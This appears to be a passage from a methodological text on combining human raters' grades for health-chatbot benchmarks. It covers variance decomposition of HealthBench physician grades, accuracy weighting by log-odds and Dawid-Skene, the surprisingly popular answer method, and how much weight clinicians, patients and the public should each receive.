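Asking raters for reasons helps to separate mistakes from defensible readings. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, labelled whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. In a later round, they judged whether their own and each other's labels and reasons made sense. One item began with one vote for "implies", two for "neither" and one for "contradicts". After the annotators reviewed their own reasons, only the two votes for "neither" remained, so the three-way split came from two errors.

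*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses this procedure to define an individual error as a label that a rater gave for a reason they later reject. This definition protects minority views, because a lone dissenter who still stands by their reason has not made an error. But it also protects raters who are confidently wrong, so for health answers it needs to be paired with a factual check.

People's accounts of their own judgments are also incomplete. Lin and colleagues tried to make a language model reproduce each of nine experts' scores for proposals. When they added an expert's stated criteria to basic background information, the model did worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote those criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. A patient who calls a response "unclear" may have found it cold, so a follow-up question would be more informative than the word alone.

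### How much comes from the rater, the criterion and the case

Testing raters one by one is slow, but a large set of grades allows a statistical shortcut, which is to split the variance of the grades (1 for met, 0 for not met) into parts:

total variance = variance from raters + variance from criteria + everything else

The rater part is large if some people are consistently strict and others lenient. The criterion part is large if responses meet some criteria much more often than others. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model to HealthBench's 60,896 physician grades, which cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one consensus criterion.

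| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement in these data, so correcting for lenient and harsh graders would achieve very little. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, and the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

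The criterion's 15.8% mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, so it should not be read as the share of disagreement that comes from bad wording. When the researchers analysed disagreement itself, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. The evidence is limited, because they compared 34 existing general criteria and did not rewrite any.

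They describe the remaining 81.8% as noise, made up of physicians' different reactions to particular cases and their inconsistency from one moment to the next. This overstates the disagreement, because the model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad responses that physicians agree about. As a rough correction, if two grades differ in 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.1125, or about 62% of the total. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves about 60 points of disagreement specific to the case. The other 22 points or so of the 81.8% are differences between responses that physicians agree about.

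Sixty points is still by far the largest part, and it has been hard to predict. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disagreement. Criteria with more value-laden language produced more disagreement, but the model with wording and length explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. A prediction from simple features such as length scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and one based on the meaning of the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians disagreed most often on middling responses, but this is partly arithmetic, because a case on which everyone agrees cannot have a middling pass rate.

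### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest lead came from tags that physicians had attached to some conversations in a separate process. The tags distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty in medicine itself. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 tagged cases:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
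| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context and ambiguous phrasing together more than doubled the odds of disagreement (the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, though the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. This may be because two physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a response reflects that uncertainty.

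Missing context alone seems to matter less than you would infer from the odds ratio of 2.55. Another set of tags marks whether a conversation contains enough context. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56.

Explained variance is a poor guide to the practical importance of these effects. Whether two graders disagree is a yes-or-no outcome with a lot of chance in it, so even a strong cause explains little of the variance. The paper plays down the effects because the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. But if cases with missing or ambiguous information had the same disagreement rate as cases with no uncertainty, the overall rate in this sample would fall by nearly a third, from about 19% to 13%.

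Nobody added the missing facts, so it is unknown whether disagreement would really fall. The comparison used different conversations, which may differ in other ways. An experiment would randomly split graders into two groups, show both the same response and criterion, and give only one group the extra facts. Adding facts also changes what the benchmark tests, since real patients leave things out and a good response often asks about them. It may be better to leave the facts out and make the criterion specific, for example "asks how long the fever has lasted".

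The data also have only two graders for 94.1% of the cases, so there is rarely a majority to show which grade is unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so slips can't be separated from stable opinions. The panel included no patients or community raters, so it can't show how those groups differ from physicians, and the physicians' 2.4% doesn't mean that the choice of grader hardly matters.

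### What clearer instructions achieve

Rating an answer sentence by sentence can help raters agree, but only on some qualities. The physicians in the patient-question study rated half of their answers as a whole and the other half sentence by sentence, and later swapped methods. For correctness, agreement rose from about 83% on whole answers to 93% on single sentences. For relevance, it fell from about 81% to 55%. A rater can check a factual claim on its own, but judging whether a sentence is relevant is hard without the rest of the answer.

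Physicians' own answers also scored higher for correctness when rated by sentence (0.99) than when rated whole (0.78). Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had marked short ones down for saying less, even when everything in them was right. Rating six sentences took almost twice as long as rating a whole answer (460 seconds against 239), but rating three gave similar results for about half the work. The study had no lay raters and did not vary the wording of the criteria.

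Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested instructions more directly, though on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
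| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' version, for more than two raters. The short definition didn't increase agreement, and people who received it seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines produced much more agreement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants consistent grades, but it doesn't show that the people with guidelines had come to share a view of what is hateful, because they had agreed to apply someone else's.

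Röttger and colleagues call this approach prescriptive. The guidelines set out one view, and raters apply it whether or not they share it. Disagreement then means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and either problem should be fixed. The descriptive approach asks raters for their own views, as a survey does. Low agreement is then a finding about people rather than a sign of poor work. Descriptive labels need many more raters, since a handful of people cannot represent a population. They can also contain mistakes, which look like differences of opinion unless raters explain their labels.

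A health rubric can include both prescriptive and descriptive criteria. "Gives the correct maximum dose" should be prescriptive, because a parent's opinion about the dose is irrelevant. "A worried parent can understand and act on it" should be descriptive if the aim is to learn what parents understand. A designer could replace it with "uses no sentence longer than 20 words" and get almost perfect agreement, but would no longer learn whether parents understand the response. Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against failing to choose between the two approaches, because the resulting data neither reflect one standard nor capture a range of opinions. Many health benchmarks risk this by collecting a few clinicians' judgments on a loosely worded criterion and then reporting a single score.

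### Disagreement within groups and between them

Once slips, unclear wording and missing facts have been dealt with, it matters whether the remaining disagreement is mainly between groups. If clinicians disagree with each other as much as they disagree with patients, giving each group its own vote will not separate the opposing views. *Measuring intergroup agreement and disagreement* (Panda, Paranjpe and Gore, 2018) offers a simple measure, the average kappa over every pair of raters with one from each group. This average is hard to interpret without comparing it with agreement within the groups.

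Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, combine the two in a ratio:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Both parts use Krippendorff's alpha or a close relative. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and a ratio below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that members' views differ quite a bit.

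To check whether a result could be luck, they use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among the raters many times and counts how often a random grouping gives a result at least as extreme. In the fever example, one of three clinicians and all three patients said "met" on criterion A. Two of the six pairs of raters within the same group disagree (33%), compared with six of the nine pairs across groups (67%). Eight of the 20 ways to choose which three raters to call clinicians give a gap just as large, so a random grouping would produce one 40% of the time. Three people per group are too few to establish a difference this way.

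Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people in the United States had each rated for safety. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but gender combined with race did. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.26, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, meaning they agreed less with each other than with everyone else, so treating them as if they shared one opinion would have been a mistake. "Patients" could be just as misleading a category if people who have lived with an illness for years disagree with those just diagnosed.

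A high ratio shows that a group shares something, which could be a value or an error. The German patients who rated harmful answers highly would look like a united group with its own perspective, and so would doctors who had all learned the same outdated rule. Before anyone treats such a split as a difference in values, someone has to check the facts and ask both sides for their reasons.

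## Weighting raters by how often they are right

Criterion A in the fever example is whether the response correctly states which signs need urgent care. Medical evidence settles this, regardless of the raters' opinions. Some raters are more likely than others to judge it correctly, so there is a good case for using an accuracy weight, which counts a rater's grades more heavily the more often that rater is right.

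### Condorcet's jury theorem

A mathematical result also supports counting everyone equally. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his result in modern form. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

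If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 15 is right 79% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 15 is right 35% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which is unlikely on a mixed panel. Suppose that on criterion A each clinician is right 90% of the time, each patient 60% and each community rater 55%. A majority of the three clinicians would be right 97% of the time, but a majority of all 15 raters only 86% of the time. The 12 additional raters make the result worse, even though each is right more often than not, because each of their votes counts as much as a clinician's. It would take about 360 independent community raters to match the three clinicians.

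### The log-odds rule

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best way to combine voters of unequal accuracy in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). No rule is right more often than a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, list the conditions. Raters must judge independently, the two answers must be equally likely to be correct beforehand, both kinds of mistake must be equally bad, and each rater must be as accurate when one answer is correct as when the other is.

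The weight follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a rater with accuracy p grades a criterion as met. If the response really meets it, this happens with probability p, and if not, with probability 1 − p. The grade therefore multiplies the odds that the criterion is met by p/(1 − p). A grade of "not met" divides the odds by the same amount. When raters err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

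log odds of "met" = log of the starting odds + weights of raters who said "met" − weights of raters who said "not met"

If the two answers start out equally likely, the first term is zero, and the side with more total weight is more likely to be right. Choosing the more likely answer for each pattern of grades gives the fewest errors overall.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
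| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A clinician who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 11 community raters who are each right 55% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. As *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, a rater who is consistently wrong is still useful, because the opposite of each grade is usually right.

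### Weighting the grades on criterion A

With the same accuracies, the grades on criterion A add up as follows (the totals use unrounded weights):

| Raters | Weight each | Total for "met" | Total for "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (1 met, 2 not met) | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Patients (3 met) | 0.41 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Community raters (8 met, 1 not met) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| All | | 5.02 | 4.60 |

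"Met" wins by 0.42, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the response meets the criterion. If the patients' accuracy is 0.55 instead of 0.60, "not met" wins by 4.60 to 4.40, and the chance falls to 45%. The result also flips if the clinicians' accuracy is 0.94 instead of 0.90, so in a case this close the probability is more informative than the grade.

The other conditions matter just as much. Starting from HealthBench's 77% rate of "met" grades would add 1.21 to the "met" side, enough for "met" to win in either version. But if passing a response with the wrong urgent signs is four times as bad as failing a correct one, "met" should win only when its odds exceed 4 to 1. With the original accuracies and even starting odds, this adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the "not met" side, which then wins by 5.98 to 5.02.

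Under these assumptions, the weighted vote and the clinicians' majority alone are each right 97.2% of the time, after rounding. They differ in fewer than one case in 500, so a split like the one in the fever example, in which lay raters outweigh most of the clinicians, should be very rare. If a real panel often produced such splits, then probably either the estimated accuracies were wrong or the raters' errors were not independent.

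### Shared errors

Raters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and working conditions. For example, parents who have all heard that teething causes high fevers will tend to miss the same errors. Their agreement is then closer to one piece of evidence than to the many separate pieces it looks like.

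A rough correction comes from the variance of an average. If the errors of n equally variable raters have an average correlation of r with each other, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. The 11 lay raters who said "met" would count for 11/3, or 3.7, if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. Even a thousand such raters would count for fewer than five. Reducing the lay raters' weight on the "met" side to a third lowers that side's total from 5.02 to 3.14, so "not met" wins. Applying the same correlation to the two clinicians who said "not met" only lowers their side to 3.86. The formula is exact for averages and approximate for votes, but it shows how much of a large majority's apparent strength can come from repetition.

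Clinicians share errors too. Ten clinicians from the same hospital whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count for only as much as 2.7 clinicians whose errors are independent. If an outdated guideline misleads most physicians on one question in ten, even a very large panel of physicians will be right at most 90% of the time. Recruiting people with different training or sources of information can help more than just recruiting more people, if the new raters are accurate enough.

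### Testing raters on known answers

The weights are useful only if someone can estimate each rater's accuracy. The most direct method is to mix in test responses with known correct grades and count how many each rater gets right. For a health rubric, the correct grades should come from evidence such as clinical studies, not from the majority opinion of other clinicians.

Small tests can produce extreme weights, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. A rater who gets all ten test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, and would outvote everyone else on the panel. When accuracies are estimates, no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a weight of p − ½, where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. This keeps every weight between −½ and ½, but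 it also prevents the rule from making full use of one outstanding expert. Another common fix adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, which gives a log-odds weight of 2.40.

Estimating a rater's accuracy well takes many more than ten questions. With 20 questions, the estimate for a rater whose true accuracy is 0.60 has a standard error of 0.11. Estimating that accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 370 questions. In the fever example, a difference of 0.05 in the patients' accuracy changes the result.

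A single accuracy figure can also reward the wrong habit. If 97% of responses contain no dangerous advice, a rater who never reports danger is right 97% of the time and would have a weight of 3.48. The solution is to estimate two rates for each rater. A grade of "met" then has the weight

ln(chance of saying "met" when it is met / chance of saying "met" when it is not)

If a rater always gives the same answer, both chances are 1, so the weight is zero. This matters especially for lay raters, who are more likely to miss harmful errors.

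Some questions call for a number, such as how many toddlers in a thousand with a certain kind of fever have a serious infection. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts on questions like these. It works as follows:

1. Experts answer test questions whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one they give a low value, a middle value and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
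2. The organisers count how often the truth falls into each of the four ranges that these values create. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one truth below the low value, nine on each side of the middle value and one above the high value.
3. A statistical test turns this count into a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
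4. An information score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges.
5. The weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

Suppose the true answers to 20 questions fall evenly across an expert's four ranges, five in each. The expert is badly overconfident, because ten answers lie outside their 90% intervals when only two should. Their calibration score is about 0.0001, so a cut-off of 0.05 would remove them from the panel. The model therefore removes people who misjudge how uncertain they should be, as well as favouring those who are close to the truth on average.

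### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for the common situation in which nobody has an answer key. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where the true value is often unavailable. The algorithm starts with a guess at the correct grades, usually from the share of votes for each. It then alternates between two steps, described in Toloka's software documentation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. One step uses the current probabilities of the correct grades to estimate each rater's error rates, and the other uses those error rates to recalculate the probabilities. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

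A small invented case shows the process. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, grade ten responses on one criterion. All three agree on five responses, Cleo disagrees with the other two on four, and Ben disagrees with the other two on one. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that "met" and "not met" are equally likely and that each rater has a single accuracy. (The full method estimates how common each grade is, and gives each rater a separate error rate for each correct grade.)

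At the start, the majority's grade has a probability of 1 when all three agree and 2/3 when one dissents. Ana always sides with the majority, so her expected number of correct grades is 5 + 5 × 2/3, or 8.33 out of 10. Ben's is 8 and Cleo's is 7. These accuracies give log-odds weights, which change the probabilities:

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's accuracy | 0.83 | 0.92 |
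| Ben's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Cleo's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Chance that the majority is right when Cleo dissents | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Chance that the majority is right when Ben dissents | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Cleo looks less accurate after each round because she often disagrees with two people who agree with each other, and her dissents then count for less. This is reasonable if the three make independent mistakes. But the calculation would be the same if Cleo were a clinician and the other two were parents who shared a false belief. Independence matters even more here than when raters take a test, because agreement is the only evidence of accuracy. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, only one physician and one equity expert noticed the false claim about skin thickness, and this method would have given their ratings less weight as a result.

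Including some responses with known grades reduces this danger, because the algorithm can hold those grades fixed while it estimates the rest.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, offer a way to identify the correct answer when only a minority gives it, without knowing anyone's track record. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

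In this method, each person also predicts how others will vote, and the chosen answer is the one that gets more votes than predicted. People who answered "yes", thinking Philadelphia was the capital, expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital was Harrisburg answered "no" but expected to be in the minority, since they understood why others would get it wrong. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people predicted on average, and "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

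On criterion A, 12 of the 15 raters (80%) said "met". If the raters had predicted on average that 90% would, "not met" would win, because it got 20% of the votes against an expected 10%. This could happen if the response left out a warning sign that few parents know about. Clinicians who noticed the omission would expect most lay raters to miss it, while the lay raters would see no reason for anyone to object. If the average prediction were 70%, "met" would win.

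Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the answer best supported by the evidence, given a very large group of ideal reasoners who know how the votes would split if each answer were true. Real raters who find the prediction difficult may guess an even split, which moves the result back towards an ordinary majority. A rater can also dishonestly predict that few people will choose an answer in order to help it win. If the available evidence is misleading, the best-supported answer may still be wrong.

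In seven experiments with 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people had mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly.

### Tests on medical images

Photographs of skin lesions make good tests because a biopsy can show who was right. In one of these experiments, 25 dermatologists judged lesions in photographs from a set of 80 as benign or malignant. The surprisingly popular answers agreed with the biopsies better than the answers chosen by majority voting or by either of two methods based on confidence. But the test was small, and only 12 or 13 dermatologists saw each version of the survey. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 people, the method's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

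Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) analysed far more data in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training*. The grades came from 315 users of a phone app who sorted images of skin lesions into seven types. Three quarters of the images each user saw were training images with known answers, so users got feedback and the researchers could measure each user's accuracy. The researchers tested the aggregation rules on the other 1,511 images, which had about 24 grades each.

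One randomly chosen grade was right 56.9% of the time, and an equal vote among all the users who graded an image was right 78.2% of the time. Dermatologists working alone had averaged 74.7% in an earlier study. Using only the most accurate user for each image gave 78.0%, the best seven gave 80.3% and the best 21 gave 78.4%. Selecting good raters improved on equal voting by about two percentage points at most, and even that slightly overstates the gain, because seven was the panel size that happened to do best on the test images.

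The top user was also less accurate than the equal vote when all seven types of lesion counted equally, at 69.0% against 78.2%. This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy because 60% of the test set was ordinary moles, so someone could do well overall while missing rarer and more dangerous lesions.

This is encouraging evidence for crowds, but it applies less to typical lay raters. About 65% of the users were medical or pre-medical students, and only 10% said they had no medical experience. They also competed for daily prizes and learned from their mistakes, unlike most people who grade chatbot answers.

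In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined several radiologists' independent judgments on whether to call a patient back for more tests after breast cancer screening. They tried a majority vote, a quorum (calling the patient back if enough radiologists recommend it) and a weighted quorum. All three rules found more cancers and caused fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. A quorum can be set below half, which is useful when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

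### Depth of expertise

Professional titles are a crude substitute for measured accuracy. A dermatologist and a paediatrician are both clinicians, but they probably aren't equally good at judging advice about a toddler's fever. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, looked at how depth of expertise changes ratings, using AI-written reports on computer science. In one condition, four experts rated reports on existing questions in or near their fields. In the other, the same four and a fifth expert each wrote questions about topics they knew intimately and rated reports on those. The researchers compared the experts' choices between pairs of reports with those of an LLM judge:

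| Quality | Agreement with the judge, in or near their field | Agreement with the judge, on their own topic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four qualities below | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations support the claims they accompany | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims have enough support from citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Overall, the experts agreed less with the judge when they knew the topic best. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is closer to a general researcher than to a specialist. If that is right, measuring raters' accuracy by their agreement with an LLM judge would give less weight to the people who know most.

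The study is too small to establish this. With 60 comparisons in one condition and 75 in the other, the eight-point difference in overall agreement has a standard error of about eight points, even if every comparison is independent. The questions and one of the AI systems also differed between conditions. In a more revealing follow-up, the experts reconsidered relevance ratings on which the judge had disagreed with them. They kept their own rating about equally often in both conditions (15–17%), but switched to the judge's answer more often when the topic was only near their field. On their own topics, they more often treated the disagreement as subjective. Knowing more about a subject may make people more aware that a question has several defensible answers, which an accuracy score would count as inconsistency.

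### When disagreement isn't error

Nitzan and Paroush's result applies to people who have identical objectives but differ in their ability to achieve them. Patients and clinicians don't always have the same objectives. Suppose the criterion is "the response gives enough weight to quality of life", and Cleo, who has lived with a chronic illness for 20 years, disagrees with Ana and Ben because she cares about different things. The Dawid-Skene algorithm would still estimate her accuracy at 0.61 and falling. It would treat her values as errors, with higher confidence if the majority against her were larger.

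An accuracy weight has no meaning for a criterion without a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. If one parent finds a reply comforting and another finds it patronising, neither has missed a fact about how comforting it is for everyone. Either parent's p would be the probability of agreeing with whoever decided the "correct" answer.

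Defenders of accuracy weights can reply that researchers could estimate accuracy separately for each criterion and each group, instead of using one number per person. They could test even criterion B, "a worried parent can understand and act on it", which looks subjective, by giving the response to a separate group of parents and checking whether they know what to do. Suppose patients predict the result of this test with an accuracy of 0.85, clinicians with 0.60 and community raters with 0.55. "Not met" would then win on criterion B by 4.67 to 3.55, because the patients' grades would count for about four times as much as the clinicians'. The same panel can therefore give clinicians more weight on medical facts and patients more weight on what patients understand.

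This is a good solution where such a test exists, but it requires many grades. With 11 criteria and three groups of raters, there are 33 accuracies to estimate. Each takes about 370 test grades, for a total of more than 12,000, although members of a group can share the work if they are similarly accurate.

Running the Dawid-Skene algorithm separately within each group also keeps it from scoring a small group's raters as inaccurate because they disagree with a larger group. It doesn't protect minorities within a group, and it produces a separate answer for each group. Choosing between those answers may require representation weights, which reflect how much say each group should have rather than how accurate it is. A practical way to tell whether accuracy weights suit a question is to check whether someone could write the answer key without first asking the raters what they prefer. Someone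 could do this for the maximum dose of a medicine, but not for whether a reply feels respectful.

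## Weighting groups by their claim to a say

Two parents can know the same facts about fever and still want different things from a chatbot. One wants to hear every possible danger, and the other wants to hear first that the child will probably be fine. When whole groups differ like this, each group's representation weight has to be based on its claim to a say.

Health economists have argued about such claims for decades, because public health systems need a number for how bad it is to live with an illness. The systems combine that number with length of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) reports that England and Wales prefer the values of the general public, who imagine having the illness, while Sweden prefers the values of people who have it.

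*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles and found that writers often confuse the question of who can best judge how good or bad a state of health is with the question of who should influence policy. Both questions also arise with rubrics. Patients know what the illness is like, which is a reason to trust their judgment on certain facts and so supports an accuracy weight. They also have to live with the result, which supports a representation weight even where they know no more than anyone else.

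### Whose view counts

The case for giving clinicians more weight rests on duty as well as knowledge. Doctors and nurses must put a patient's welfare first, and they can lose their licences for dangerous advice. They also see harms that most patients never do, such as what happens to a child whose parents waited too long to seek care. The German patients who rated harmful answers highly could not protect their own interests against a danger they had not noticed. But seeing a danger doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much of it another person should accept. A clinician may know that a drug adds three months of life and causes constant nausea, but the patient may still refuse it. Defenders can reply that someone must be responsible for a minimum standard, since a reckless response also reaches people who never agreed to the risk. That justifies giving clinicians extra weight on safety, but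 it does little to support their claim to judge tone or comfort. The argument is also weaker for a rater than for a treating doctor, because the rater has no patient to answer to.

Patients live with the result, and they know things about illness that healthy people get wrong. People tend to underestimate how well they would adapt to a physical condition, partly because they imagine going blind, for example, and not the years of being blind. Critics usually object that adaptation distorts patients' judgment too. Some patients lower their expectations or deny how ill they are, and someone used to curt doctors may rate a curt chatbot highly. Critics add that patients have a vested interest in treatment. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients often rate their own health higher than the public does. This makes treatment look less valuable, which is the opposite of what we would expect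 if they were acting out of self-interest. Adaptation can also be a real improvement, as when someone masters a wheelchair and takes up a new sport. Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the most accurate source on what an illness is like, but they leave open who should decide policy.

The public has a claim to a say in public healthcare because it pays for it and any member of the public may fall ill. Some economists appeal to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, in this case whether they will be ill. The argument from paying taxes applies poorly to a private company's chatbot, but the argument from future need applies well, because many people ask about symptoms before they have a diagnosis. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff objected in 2012 that the public has neither the patient's experience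 nor the doctor's knowledge, and so "seems to be the least authoritative group". One reply is to inform people before asking them. In a study that Brazier and colleagues describe, members of the public listened to recordings of people explaining how they had adapted to rheumatoid arthritis, and then rated life with the disease as less bad. It is hard to prove that the listeners had become better informed rather than moved towards the answer they had just heard.

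Giving every rater equal weight avoids ranking these claims, and nobody has to decide whether a nurse with diabetes is a clinician or a patient. But whoever recruits the panel then sets each group's influence by deciding how many of its members to include. A designer can correct for this by weighting raters to match the population. If 1% of the population has an illness, though, patients get only 1% of the say over answers that hardly anyone else will read. Weighting raters to match the likely users of the response is more defensible, but it reopens the argument about who is affected.

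### Three ways to count the groups

Let s₍g₎ be the share of group g that finds a criterion met, and v₍g₎ the group's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

combined share = Σ v₍g₎s₍g₎

Equal weight per person sets each group's weight to its share of the panel. In the fever example, that is 0.2 for the three clinicians, 0.2 for the three patients and 0.6 for the nine community raters. Equal weight per group gives each a third. A third rule ignores the weights and scores each response by the lowest share it gets from any group, so the best response is the one with the highest minimum. Researchers who study software that recommends one thing to several people call adding up everyone's ratings "additive utilitarian" and going by the least satisfied member "least misery". *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a paper on such software, treats who has the right to choose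 between these rules as a separate question, because the rules can lead to different recommendations.

If a criterion counts as met when the combined share is above one half, the three rules give three different scores for the same grades:

| Rule | A: share "met" | B: share "met" | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 0.80 | 0.47 | A met, B not met | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Equal weight per group | 0.74 | 0.56 | both met | 13/13 = 1 |
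| Lowest group | 0.33 | 0.33 | neither met | 0 |

The first row shows pooling, where recruiting 90 community raters instead of nine would raise their combined weight from 60% to 94%. In the second row, criterion B depends on the three clinicians, who each have three times the weight of a community rater. If one of them changed their grade, B's share would fall to 0.44 and the score to 0.62. A small panel with that much influence should at least contain people whose grades are stable.

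The lowest-group rule gives every group something close to a veto, because a criterion passes only if every group approves it. This is attractive for criteria about dangerous advice but much less so for criteria about style, since each added group makes failure more likely. If each group independently has an 80% chance of approving a criterion, three groups will all approve it 51% of the time, and six groups 26% of the time.

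Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from the cut-off at one half. If the response earns partial credit instead, so that a share of 0.80 on criterion A is worth 6.4 of its 8 points, the rules in both rows give 0.67. Under partial credit, the lowest-group rule gives 0.33 if it takes the minimum on each criterion, or 0.59 if it takes the lowest of the three groups' total scores.

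Designers can also set unequal weights by formula. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, gives each of seven groups, including technical experts and affected communities, a score that partly reflects its expertise and how strongly a decision affects it. A group's weight is proportional to e raised to that score, so one extra point multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. The formula leaves open the disputed question of how many points expertise should earn compared with being affected, so someone still has to decide that.

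### Putting groups on a common scale

These rules become less fair when groups use the rating scale differently. The crowdworkers in the empathy study, for example, usually gave higher scores than the experts. Under the lowest-group rule, a group that habitually gives low ratings decides nearly every case. Under an average, the group that spreads its ratings most widely most influences how the responses rank.

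The common remedy is to standardise each group's ratings by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (rating − group's average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose clinicians and patients rate three responses out of 10, and both groups have equal weight:

| Response | Clinicians | Patients | Average rating | Clinicians' z | Patients' z | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
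| X | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | −0.71 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.71 | −1.22 | −0.97 |

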